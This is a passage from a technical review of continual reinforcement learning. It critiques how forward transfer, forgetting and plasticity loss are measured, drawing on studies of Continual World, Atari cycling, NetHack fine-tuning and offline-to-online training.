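|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.20 | 54 |
| Exploration policy | 0.09 | 28 |
| Actor | 0.06 | 30 |
| All three | 0.35 | 70 |

The critic contributes the most, and the three effects add up almost exactly to the combined one. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, so an agent with a better critic at the start of a block learns faster, even though only the actor is needed to perform a task. A transferred critic helps when it can keep changing. When the researchers carried over the critic but froze everything except its output layer, FT was negative for all 100 pairs, with an average of −1.29. Reusing a frozen network this way is common in image recognition.

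They then built an agent called ClonEx-SAC from the choices that worked best. To prevent forgetting, it trains the actor to imitate outputs recorded at the end of each earlier block, but it doesn't protect the critic. At each task switch, it tries every earlier policy on the new task and uses the one with the highest return to collect the first data.

On CW20, ClonEx-SAC had an FT of 0.54 and a final success rate of 87%, compared with 80% for PackNet. The exploration rule seems to matter most when tasks repeat, because the agent can find a policy that already solves the task. When Wołczyk and colleagues added the same rule to EWC, its FT on CW20 rose from −0.14 to 0.28.

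ClonEx-SAC's FT of 0.54 is above the old reference level of 0.46, but the comparison isn't fair because the old level came from agents that explored at random. With better exploration, the reference level is 0.55, which ClonEx-SAC nearly matches. The reference level therefore depends on the agent's design as well as the tasks, and researchers need to recalculate it whenever they change the agent.

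### The same score in recent papers

Researchers still use the formula, often with other tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FAME, which uses one network to learn each new task and another, the meta learner, to store what the agent has learned so far. They tested it on three random sequences of ten Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each. They compared it with Reset, among other methods, which starts with a new network at every task switch.

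| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.093 | 0.710 | 0.000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.037 | 0.427 | −0.265 |
| PackNet | 0.491 | 0.000 | −0.194 |
| FAME-KL | 0.733 | 0.073 | 0.022 |
| FAME-WD | 0.767 | 0.023 | −0.003 |

Reset has an FT of exactly zero because it is the from-scratch baseline, so the formula compares its learning curve with itself. The other scores are therefore relative to an agent that throws away everything it knows, and fine-tuning and PackNet learned new tasks less well than that agent.

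Reset also has a higher forgetting score than fine-tuning because it had more success to lose. Adding forgetting to final success gives the success rate at the end of each block, which was about 80% for Reset and about 46% for fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues credit FAME with superior forward transfer. It does transfer better than fine-tuning and PackNet, but the better of its two versions scored only 0.022 with a standard error of 0.015, which is hard to distinguish from zero. FAME learns a new Meta-World task about as well as a new agent does, and its real advantage is that it remembers the old tasks. Its design makes a result near zero likely. At each switch, it tests its previous policy, the meta learner and a random policy for ten episodes each, then continues from whichever does best. This jumpstart test lets FAME start afresh when its old policies are no use, but it could also reject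 a network that starts badly and would have learned quickly.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had a similar result in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CKA-RL, stores what it learns from each task as a set of changes to a shared network and combines these sets when a new task arrives. None of the nine methods they tested on Meta-World, including their own, had a positive average FT. CKA-RL scored highest, at −0.0032. Next was CompoNet, at −0.0055, which adds a new module to the network for each task (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024, *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*). Hu and colleagues describe the difference as an improvement of 41.82%. The arithmetic is right, but percentage changes make little sense for a score that can be zero or negative, and both scores are practically zero, with a reported variation of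 around 0.2 each.

The Continual World results also show that FT has little to do with remembering. The paper tests two forms of fine-tuning, one that ends with a single network and one that saves a copy after each task. Both had an FT of −0.2142 because they train in exactly the same way, but the final success rate was 3% for the single network and 38% for the saved copies.

Fine-tuning had clearly positive transfer in Continual World but clearly negative transfer in both of these papers, even though all three used the same formula and drew tasks from the same collection. The order of tasks is unlikely to explain the difference, since fine-tuning still scored 0.17 over random orders in 2021. The choice of tasks and the network settings also differed. Hu and colleagues reset the critic at every switch, which would remove the largest source of transfer that the 2022 study found. That alone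 shouldn't make transfer negative, though, because carrying over only the actor still gave an average of 0.06.

### Scoring returns that have no maximum

The 1 in the denominator of FT is the highest possible success rate. Returns often have no known maximum, so researchers using the formula for video games or running robots have to choose one. Sun and colleagues rescale the returns in each game so that the areas fall between 0 and 1. The choice of maximum can change FT a great deal. If the baseline's area is 200 and the agent's is 300, FT is 0.5 with a maximum of 400 and 0.125 with a maximum of 1,000.

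Hu et al. and Sun et al. both report much higher transfer on Atari than on Meta-World. For fine-tuning, FT was between 0.53 and 0.69 on sequences of different playing modes of Space Invaders or Freeway. This is plausible because the modes of one game have much more in common than two robot tasks do. But the game scores depend on how the researchers scaled the returns, so they don't show that transfer was two or three times as large as in Continual World.

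Yang, Schukat and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, changed the denominator itself. They trained agents on sequences of 50 tasks, such as running at a different target speed each time. Their method, DGCRL, stores successful sequences of actions, replays the most suitable one at the start of each attempt and gradually hands control to the policy it is training. Their version of forward transfer is

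FT = (AUC − AUC_b) / (highest area − AUC_b)

where the highest area is the largest among the agent's areas on all the tasks and the baseline's. They also add a constant C to every return to keep the areas from being negative. The constant has no effect on the score. It appears in both areas of each subtraction and cancels out, so FT has no problem with negative returns in the first place. In this respect it is better than Taylor and Stone's transfer ratio.

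The new denominator causes a different problem. It depends on how well the agent does on other tasks, so improving on one task can lower the agent's average FT. Suppose the baseline's area is 50 on each of two tasks, and the agent's areas are 60 and 70. The highest area is 70, so FT is 10/20 = 0.5 on the first task and 20/20 = 1 on the second, an average of 0.75. If the agent's area on the second task rises to 90, FT there is still 1, but FT on the first task falls to 10/40 = 0.25, and the average falls to 0.63.

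As in the original formula, the denominator can also become very small if the baseline is nearly as good as the best curve. On the Half Cheetah robot, whose rewards are never above zero, fine-tuning had an FT of −4.13, compared with 0.43 on one of the navigation tasks. It is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from learning.

Yang and colleagues kept Continual World's forgetting score but applied it to returns, and DGCRL's score was negative on all six sets of tasks. They explain that DGCRL keeps collecting better demonstrations after a task's block has ended and can use them when it returns to that task. The score uses performance at the end of the block as the agent's best level, which is often wrong when training is short.

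A weaker agent can therefore appear to forget less. On one navigation task, DGCRL had a forgetting score (lower is better) of −1.3 when it began with a full set of demonstrations and −119.8 when it began with a fifth of them. But the agent with fewer demonstrations finished with an average return of −23.0, compared with −6.7 for the agent with the full set. It had done so badly at the end of each block that it had a lot of room to improve later.

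## Repeated cycles of Atari games and the loss of the ability to learn

In Continual World, transfer fell on an agent's second pass through the tasks, and CORA's Atari agents made only two passes through their games. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained agents for up to ten passes. The agents forgot each game between visits, as expected, but they also became worse at relearning it, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

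### The same games, again and again

Most of the experiments used Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several later improvements. One agent played a fixed sequence of five or ten Atari games, including Alien, Boxing and Breakout, and then repeated the sequence. In the main experiments, each visit to a game lasted 20 million frames. Abbas and colleagues never reset the network or emptied the replay buffer. But the buffer held only 1 million frames, so when the agent returned to a game, anything it had retained from earlier visits had to be in the network's weights.

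Rainbow played fairly well on its first visit to each game. In most games, it then learned more slowly on each return and usually performed worse by the end of the visit, and in some cases it eventually stopped improving. Visits of 10 million frames produced a similar but milder decline. With visits of 50 million frames, the agent saw each game only twice in a billion frames, and its performance had already dropped on the second visit. The simpler DQN agent also declined with visits of 20 million and 50 million frames.

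The longest experiments covered 2 billion frames and took 50 days, so each was run only five times. Abbas and colleagues present them as a demonstration that such agents can fail, not as proof that they always will.

For the from-scratch baseline, they also took the shortcut of repeating a newly initialised agent's learning curve on each game for all later visits, instead of training a new agent each time. This is reasonable because a new agent should do equally well on average whenever it starts. Rainbow fell below this baseline as the visits went on.

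### Switching between modes of one game

Many Atari games have several modes with slightly different rules, so switching between modes is a milder change than switching between games. Abbas and colleagues trained Rainbow on a repeating cycle of modes within a single game, again for 20 million frames at a time. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster and performed better each time it returned to a mode. In Space Invaders, it maintained its performance in all but one mode.

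In Breakout, by contrast, the agent's performance fell over successive visits, most of all in modes that change what the player can do, such as one in which the paddle can catch and release the ball. So milder switches can leave plasticity intact, but it is hard to know in advance which ones are mild, since the agent lost plasticity in Breakout even though its modes look much alike on screen.

### Why the network stopped changing

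Abbas and colleagues then measured how far the network's weights moved in the first half of each visit to Alien. By the tenth visit, the weights moved only 20% as far as they had on the first. In an agent that played only Alien, for the same number of Alien frames, the figure was 75%.

The cycling agent's weights stopped changing even though it still had much to learn. Its training error, which measures how wrong the network's return estimates are, grew large, while the error of the agent that played only Alien fell. A large error should produce large gradients, which determine how each weight changes, yet the cycling agent's gradients had shrunk almost to nothing.

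The cause seems to be inactive units in the network. Rainbow uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that outputs zero sends no gradient to its incoming weights, so those weights don't change. In the later layers, the share of units with a non-zero output fell below 1%. The earlier layers, which process the image, stayed active, but their gradients also gradually shrank because they pass back through the later layers.

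As a remedy, Abbas and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with concatenated ReLUs, which pass on both the input and its negative:

CReLU(x) = [ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)]

CReLU turns an input of 3 into (3, 0) and an input of −3 into (0, 3), so one of its two outputs is always active unless the input is exactly zero. With CReLU, Rainbow matched or beat the from-scratch baseline on later visits to all five games in the shorter sequence. A version with fewer weights than the original network also kept its plasticity. CReLU and ReLU did about equally well when an agent trained on a single game for 100 million frames, so CReLU's advantage was specific to the changing sequence.

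Even with CReLU, the agent had to relearn each game on every visit, and in three of the five games it fell further and further behind an agent that played that game without interruption.

### What each score would report

Suppose a new agent starts a game at 0 points, averages 500 over a visit and finishes at 1,000. An agent that forgets the game between visits but can still learn does the same on every visit. An agent that has lost its plasticity averages 20 points on its sixth visit and finishes at 50. Both start from 0 again when the game next returns.

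The healthy agent has forgotten 1,000 points and the damaged one only 50. If we plotted forgetting over successive visits, the damaged agent would appear to improve.

Rainbow with ReLUs and Rainbow with CReLUs both start every visit to a game at about the level of an untrained network. Jumpstart is therefore about zero for both, even though only the agent with CReLUs could still learn.

Comparing each agent's learning curve with a new agent's separates the healthy agent from the damaged one. If 1,000 is the highest possible return, area-based forward transfer is 0 for the healthy agent and (20 − 500)/(1,000 − 500) = −0.96 for the damaged one. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) also uses a new network as the baseline. It defines loss of plasticity as the error a network reaches on the latest task after all its earlier training,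 minus the error a newly initialised network reaches on that task. This definition uses only the end of training, so it would miss an agent that learns slowly but catches up.

Some researchers use the agent's performance on repeated tasks instead. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) runs agents through five grid-world tasks twice and treats performance on the second pass as a direct measure of preserved plasticity. But an agent that remembered all five tasks perfectly would score well even if it could no longer learn.

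Comparing with a new agent also measures only the net effect of earlier training, so the benefit of useful experience can hide a loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on five classes and kept adding five more. Up to 40 classes, the classifier was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. After that it fell behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. It may have begun losing plasticity well before it fell behind.

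### Failing one task and learning the next

When an agent learns a task worse than a new agent would, it hasn't necessarily suffered a lasting loss of plasticity. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on three Meta-World tasks in a row, for 3 million steps each: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object past a wall, and closing a window. Agents trained from scratch with either SAC or PPO could learn the last two tasks. Agents fine-tuned after the sweeping task completely failed to learn to push, but then did much better at closing the window, which would be odd if their networks had lost the ability to learn.

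The usual signs of lost plasticity were mixed during the pushing task. Many units were inactive and the network's internal features had become less varied, both of which suggest a loss. But the weights were still changing a lot, and a measure of the curvature of the training error looked healthy. Four remedies for plasticity loss, including CReLU, left the agent far less successful at pushing than a new one.

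Ahn and colleagues call this negative transfer and argue that it depends on which task came before. They tested 39 pairs of tasks with both algorithms and ten seeds each, 780 runs in all. With SAC, plate-sliding tasks rarely caused or suffered negative transfer. Pushing tasks did little harm to the tasks after them but were hard to learn as the second task, and sweeping tasks both caused and suffered negative transfer. PPO was generally more vulnerable than SAC. Since PPO has no replay buffer, old data in a buffer can't be the whole explanation.

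Their own method, Reset & Distill, trains a new agent on each task, then trains a second network to imitate both that agent and samples of the earlier agents' behaviour. The table gives results for a sequence they chose because negative transfer was severe. Transfer is the success rate at the end of a task's block minus that of an agent trained from scratch, so it isn't based on the area under the learning curve.

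| | Transfer, SAC | Forgetting, SAC | Transfer, PPO | Forgetting, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.500 | 0.504 | −0.624 | 0.331 |
| ClonEx | −0.513 | 0.005 | −0.608 | 0.043 |
| Reset & Distill | −0.041 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.029 |

ClonEx and Reset & Distill have almost the same forgetting scores with SAC, but ClonEx finished its tasks an average of about 50 percentage points below a new agent. PPO seems to forget less than SAC under fine-tuning, but Ahn and colleagues warn against that comparison because PPO learned fewer of the tasks.

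They also gave a reset network access to features from the network that stored earlier skills, as in Progress and Compress. It failed to learn the pushing task, whereas a reset network without that access succeeded. Old knowledge can therefore interfere with learning even when the weights being trained are new. The experiment doesn't show whether the old features distort the critic's estimates, keep the arm from trying the movements it needs, or interfere in some other way. The study appeared at a conference in 2025 as *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*.

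### Lost plasticity or poor exploration

In supervised learning, researchers can rule out exploration as a cause of declining performance, because a classifier doesn't choose its own data. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling apart a new pair of classes, such as cats and houses. The tasks stay about equally hard, so a drop in accuracy indicates that the networks are learning less well. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse.

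Sudden task changes may cause part of this loss of the ability to learn. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each supervised task gradually into the next and found much less plasticity loss. An experiment with abrupt switches could therefore overstate the problem for an agent whose environment changes gradually.

A reinforcement-learning agent, by contrast, can fail because its network no longer learns or because it no longer gathers useful data, as Dohare and colleagues acknowledge. They used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when the friction never changed, performance rose for about 3 million steps but then declined, and after 20 million the ant was failing in every episode.

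A from-scratch baseline can't show whether a decline after a task switch would have happened without the switch, because the new agent has had less training overall and also has no experience of the earlier tasks. Testing this requires another control, an agent with the same amount of training but no switch, like the one that played only Alien.

Two remedies kept the ant learning. One was an L2 penalty, which keeps weights small. The other combined a slight L2 penalty with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of little-used units at every step. Dohare and colleagues concluded that the combination worked best.

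Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the friction experiment with 100 seeds and reached a different explanation. The ant's policy adds random noise to each action, and PPO learns the noise's standard deviation, σ. As standard PPO collapsed, σ shrank towards zero, while both remedies kept it higher. Grieco and colleagues then trained standard PPO but forced σ to follow the path it had taken in the agent with the L2 penalty. This agent performed about as well as the one with the penalty. When they tested the final policies without noise, continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than the other two.

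They conclude that σ fully explains why the remedies work, but the experiment can't establish this because they matched σ only to the L2 agent. The result also doesn't show that poor exploration was to blame, because a smaller σ makes training unstable as well as making the agent try fewer actions. The policy gradient contains the factor 1/σ, so updates become larger and more erratic as σ shrinks. In Rainbow, the gradients vanished instead, so two agents whose learning curves both show a loss of plasticity can have lost it for opposite reasons.

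Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, devised a test that separates the two explanations more cleanly. Partway through training, they freeze the network's last layers, h, and add two identical new copies, one trainable and one frozen:

output = h(x) + new trainable copy(x) − new frozen copy(x)

At first the two copies cancel out, so the agent behaves and explores exactly as before. It has the same number of trainable weights, but the ones in its last layers are new. If it then starts to improve, it had most likely stalled because of a loss of plasticity.

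The injection was tested on 57 Atari games, with one agent per game and three seeds. In both Phoenix and Assault, the agent had stopped improving before the injection. The injection doubled its final returns in Phoenix but changed nothing in Assault. At about 2,800 points, Assault begins to require an action that was of no use before, and the agent hadn't learned to try it.

Nikishin and colleagues used the test within single games. The results would be harder to interpret after a task switch, because the frozen layers would still contribute estimates from the old task, and the new layers would have to learn to cancel them.

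Researchers can also measure plasticity without looking at returns at all. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, give the network a small learning test at intervals during training. They add a random offset to each of its current outputs and train it for a fixed number of steps to produce the altered values. Plasticity is the share of the error it removes:

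plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The targets are built around the network's own outputs, so the starting error is about the same at every stage of training and results can be compared across stages. The test doesn't require a new agent or a new task, and exploration doesn't affect it. But learning random offsets isn't the same as learning a useful skill, so a network could score well on the test and still fail at a new task, as with negative transfer.

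Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on three simulated movement tasks with varying amounts of noise and tracked plasticity and the critic's largest return estimates. Plasticity fell mostly early in training. But in the hardest noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their return estimates became unstable, and less because of gradual plasticity loss.

Counting inactive units is easier than either test, but less reliable. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents cook together in a video-game kitchen, includes a ten-task sequence that agents repeat up to ten times. The loss in the area under the learning curve, relative to a single pass, was 0.166 with three passes and 0.201 with ten. The share of inactive units rose from 41% with one pass to 43% with three and 51% with ten, so most of the decline in learning came before that share had changed much.

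## A pre-trained NetHack agent that loses its early advantage

An agent can also forget a skill that its new task requires, because it has to learn something else first. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed this with agents that had learned part of a game and then continued training on the whole of it. In NetHack, the dungeon game on which CORA's MiniHack tasks are based, the pre-trained agent's average score fell from 5,218 to 647 after further training, slightly below that of an agent trained from scratch.

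### A two-room example

Wołczyk and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task with only two states, pictured here as two rooms. The agent starts in room 1. It earns 1 point each time it enters room 2 or stays there, earns nothing for staying in room 1, and loses 1 point for returning to room 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that goes straight to room 2 and stays there has a return of 10.

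One number, θ, controls the agent's behaviour in both rooms, much as shared weights do in a network. In room 1, the agent moves on with probability θ. In room 2, it stays with probability

f(θ) = 2 · |θ − 0.5|

Suppose the agent has trained only in room 2 and reached θ = 0. It behaves perfectly there, because f = 1. In the full task, however, it starts in room 1 and never leaves, so its return is 0.

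Fine-tuning raises θ in small steps. Each step makes the agent more likely to reach room 2 and less likely to stay there. Training stops at θ = 0.11, where the agent stays in room 2 with probability 0.78 and has a return of 2.22. The best policy is at θ = 1, where f is 1 again. But to get there, the agent would have to pass θ = 0.5, where it leaves room 2 as soon as it enters and its return is 0.34.

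A large network has more freedom than this, but it can lose skills in a similar way. Early in fine-tuning, nearly all of the agent's data comes from states near the start of the game. Learning from that data changes the shared weights, which also changes what the agent would do in later states. It has no data from those states to correct the damage, so when it reaches them, it has to relearn what it once knew.

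Wołczyk and colleagues call this a state coverage gap. In a related case, the imperfect cloning gap, the pre-trained agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that can handle the whole task. Small errors add up, so the copy rarely gets as far as the expert. Its skills for the later parts of the task then decay while it corrects its early mistakes.

How much an agent forgets depends on how it represents the skill. In another example, an agent walks right along a corridor to fetch an apple, then left to go home. Its input is −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its probability of moving right increases with w × input + b. An agent trained only on the way back can learn to go left by making w negative, which also sends it right on the way out. Or it can make b negative, which sends it left both times. Learning the way out then means raising b, which makes it forget the way back. When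 c was small, the agents relied more on b and forgot more. They also forgot more in longer corridors, where they took longer to reach the apple.

### Fine-tuning in NetHack

The pre-trained NetHack agent was a network that earlier researchers had trained on 115 billion recorded steps to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written program. It played only the Human Monk character and rarely left the first level of the dungeon, whereas AutoAscend often went deeper. Wołczyk and colleagues continued its training with a version of PPO, using increases in the game score as the reward. Imitation doesn't produce a critic, so they first trained one for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen.

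They compared plain fine-tuning with three ways of protecting the old skills. One was EWC's penalty on weight changes. Behavioural cloning instead penalises the agent for choosing actions differently from the pre-trained policy π*:

penalty = average over states s of KL(π*(s) ‖ π(s))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. In NetHack, the states came from about 8,000 of AutoAscend's games. Kickstarting uses the same penalty, but on the states the agent itself visits. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes for each run's final agent.

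| Agent | Score | Change from pre-trained score | Deepest level reached, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no further training | 5,218 | n/a | n/a |
| From scratch | 776 | n/a | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | −88% | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | −24% | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | +46% | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | +103% | 2.66 |

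The comparison is imperfect because Wołczyk and colleagues turned off PPO's usual bonus for random behaviour in the protected runs, and that bonus could itself have damaged a well-trained policy.

These results also support the state-coverage explanation less than they may appear to. The pre-trained agent rarely left the first level and still scored over 5,000. The fine-tuned agent also stayed there but scored 647, so it must have become worse at playing the first level, not only the levels below. Kickstarting worked best, even though it protects behaviour only in states the agent visits.

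The Monk is also a favourable choice of character. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports much lower scores for two other characters, probably because the Monk starts out good at unarmed combat and can do well early without learning to equip weapons. The score of 10,588 was twice the previous best for a neural network, but Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra has since won the whole game, on September 21, 2026.

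### Testing from chosen starting states

An agent's average score depends on the states it reaches, so it doesn't measure how the agent would play further on. Wołczyk and colleagues placed their agents directly in later parts of the game. The researchers had AutoAscend play until it first entered level 4, saved the game, and repeated this until they had 200 saves. They did the same for Sokoban, a level in which the player pushes boxes into pits. Every 25 million training steps, each agent continued from every save. The researchers counted only the points it added on level 4 and the pits it filled in Sokoban.

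On level 4, kickstarting and behavioural cloning improved the agent throughout training, while EWC helped only temporarily. On Sokoban, the agent with kickstarting struggled to keep the skill because its own early games never included that level, whereas behavioural cloning kept training the agent on the solution from AutoAscend's games. The plain agent may have dropped Sokoban for behaviour that brought more reward, since solving the level gives no immediate reward, though it unlocks valuable equipment later.

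These tests start from saved games of the expert, AutoAscend, with the health and equipment it had at that point. An agent that reached level 4 by itself might be in much worse shape. The tests therefore measure whether the agent still has a skill, not how often it will get to use it.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with connected rooms, is a clearer example of a state coverage gap. Wołczyk and colleagues pre-trained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then trained it on the whole game from Room 1. They used PPO with an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states, because the game rarely gives rewards. Throughout training, they also tested the agent from Room 7, counting an attempt as a success if it earned a coin, picked up a new item or left by a different exit.

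With plain fine-tuning, the success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached the room in normal play, but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning or EWC, the success rate stayed close to its original level throughout. The returns of the plain agent and the one with behavioural cloning did not begin to diverge until around 20 million steps, so before then the learning curves for the whole game did not show that the plain agent had lost a skill.

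Pre-training helped the plain agent in the early rooms. The agent quickly left Room 1, which it had never seen, while one trained from scratch spent a long time in the first two rooms. An agent can therefore show positive transfer in one part of a task and forgetting in another.

### Moving the known skills to the end

If the agent forgets because it reaches the familiar part of the task too late, changing when it reaches that part should change the result. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to complete several Meta-World tasks in a row within one episode. They pre-trained it on the last two, unplugging a peg and pushing an object around a wall, and varied the number of new tasks before them. The table gives area-based forward transfer on the pushing task, calculated with Continual World's formula.

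| New tasks before the known ones | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

A single new task removed most of the benefit. The values for plain fine-tuning are uncertain (the first has a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.43), but the gap between plain fine-tuning and the protected agents is large in every row. When the researchers put the two known tasks first, plain fine-tuning showed no forgetting and did as well as the protected agents or slightly better. This is strong evidence for the state-coverage explanation, because only the position of the skills had changed.

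Forgetting also occurred when the new part of the task was similar to the known part. In another test, the first two tasks were copies of the known ones with a constant added to every observation. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused complete forgetting.

### What the usual scores miss

An untrained network would almost certainly score below the 776 that the from-scratch agent reached after all its training, so the pre-trained NetHack agent's jumpstart was at least about 4,400 points. After fine-tuning, it scored slightly lower than the from-scratch agent. Pre-trained critics can lose an early advantage in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a critic pre-trained on 64 robot tasks gave a much higher initial success rate on new objects than one trained from scratch. The gap closed after one round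 of training, and then the pre-trained critic fell behind.

The usual forgetting scores require retesting the agent on an earlier task. The NetHack agent has no earlier task, because it learned by imitating play in the same game. In Montezuma's Revenge, researchers could treat the later rooms as the earlier task, but a single test at the end of training would miss much of the loss, because the agent had partly relearned Room 7 by then. They would have to test it from Room 7 while it was still learning the early rooms.

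Averages can also hide losses behind gains, as they did across CORA's tasks. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separate the two for language models that learn to solve maths, logic and programming problems. Let m(q, t) be the success rate on problem q at time t, and m*(q, t) the best success rate on that problem so far. Then

attained gain = average of m*(q, t) − m(q, 0)

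unrecovered loss = average of m*(q, t) − m(q, t)

and the change in the average success rate is the gain minus the loss. The set of training problems stays the same throughout, but the model only learns from those it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and that group changes as it improves.

To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate them, either in the original order or shuffled. For one model on competition maths, training in the original order gained 15.6 percentage points and lost 7.9, a net improvement of 7.7. Shuffling gained 14.0 and lost 3.6, a net improvement of 10.4. The model trained in the original order learned more but also forgot more. Judged by average success rate alone, it would look like a slower learner.

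The same calculation would work for a set of saved starting states in a game. But as with Continual World's reference level, noise would tend to inflate both quantities unless each test included many attempts.

### Drops at the start of online training

Many agents now learn first from a fixed set of recorded data, known as offline training, and then continue by interacting with the environment, known as online training. The task may stay exactly the same, but performance often drops when the data changes. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, measure the drop as

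degradation = (worst return during fine-tuning − starting return) / starting return

An agent that starts at 80 and falls to 20 scores −0.75. Like Worst Transfer, this score tends to be negative even for an agent that never changed.

Wang and colleagues tested several methods designed to limit such drops, starting with near-optimal policies for simulated robots, but none fully prevented a severe drop. They also fine-tuned policies of varying quality with SAC on three robots. On two of the three, every agent fell to roughly the level of random behaviour before recovering. All of them eventually did better than SAC without offline training, so comparing only final performance would miss the drop.

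Besides forgetting, errors in the critic's value estimates could also cause the loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that the critic overestimates the value of states missing from the recorded data. When the agent explores near such a state, the Bellman equation passes the inflated estimate back to the actions that lead there, and the agent pursues a bad route until experience corrects the estimate. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found the opposite error. Some offline methods deliberately give unfamiliar actions low values, which then spread through the critic's estimates for the new data.

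Zhou and colleagues distinguish "unlearning", a drop from which the agent may recover, from "forgetting", where recovery is nearly impossible. On a simulated kitchen task, two common offline methods, IQL and CQL, fell to a success rate of nearly 0% when training continued without the old data, and neither recovered. A third, CalQL, recovered but barely improved on its starting level. The critics' errors stayed small on new data but grew on the old data, which fits the idea that skills decay where the agent no longer practices them. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the problem by letting the frozen pre-trained policy collect the first 5,000 steps. Agents in Continual World also benefited from exploring with their old policies at first.

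Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, treat the move to online training as a continual-learning problem and split the best performance an agent reaches into three parts:

best performance = starting level + stability + plasticity

The starting level is the average return in the recorded data or that of the pre-trained policy, whichever is higher. Stability is the lowest performance during fine-tuning minus that level, and plasticity is the highest performance minus the lowest. Suppose two agents start at 80 and reach 90, one by steady improvement and the other after falling to 0. The first has a stability of 0 and a plasticity of 10, and the second has −80 and 90. A collapse therefore raises the plasticity score, so the score is a poor measure of the network's remaining ability to learn.

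Li and colleagues used the starting level to predict which methods would work best. They expected methods that preserve the pre-trained policy to do best when that policy was better than the recorded data, and methods that keep training on the data to do best when the data was better. Their predictions were right in 45 of 63 settings, and the opposite happened in only 3.

A drop can be deeper when the task also changes. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares online training on the original task with training under stronger gravity, more friction and altered rewards. Across four pairs of tasks, CalQL's average drop was 3.4 on the original version and 13.4 on the changed one. The paper's own method, HiP3, which chooses among several pre-trained policies, had average drops of 7.9 and 12.7.

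The paper also reports HiP3's recovery time, which is how long the agent took to return to its performance just before fine-tuning. This target is fixed, unlike the moving one in DARPA's programme. The median over 24 runs was 12,000 steps, and every run recovered within 38,000 of its 100,000 steps. Recovery took about as long on the changed tasks as on the original ones, even though performance dropped further. But a policy that starts badly on a changed task only has to return to that poor performance, so a short recovery time may not mean that it has adapted well.

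## Abrupt scenario changes in simulated parking and damaged robots

An agent with a replay buffer can seem to remember an old task only because the buffer still contains experience from it. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a team in Dublin trained simulated cars on four kinds of parking space in turn: perpendicular, diagonal at 25°, diagonal at 50°, and parallel. Only the angle of the space changed, so the team thought an agent might learn all four easily.

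### Parking at four angles

The team compared PPO, SAC and Drama, which learns a world model and trains a PPO policy inside it. They ran PPO and SAC five times each and Drama three times. Each task block lasted 500,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps, the team gave the agent 30 test attempts and recorded its success rate. An attempt failed if the car crashed or ran out of time.

After the first switch, PPO and Drama rapidly lost the ability to park in perpendicular spaces as they learned 25° parking. SAC kept this ability through the second switch, at step 1 million, and began to lose it at about step 1.25 million, halfway through the block on 50° parking.

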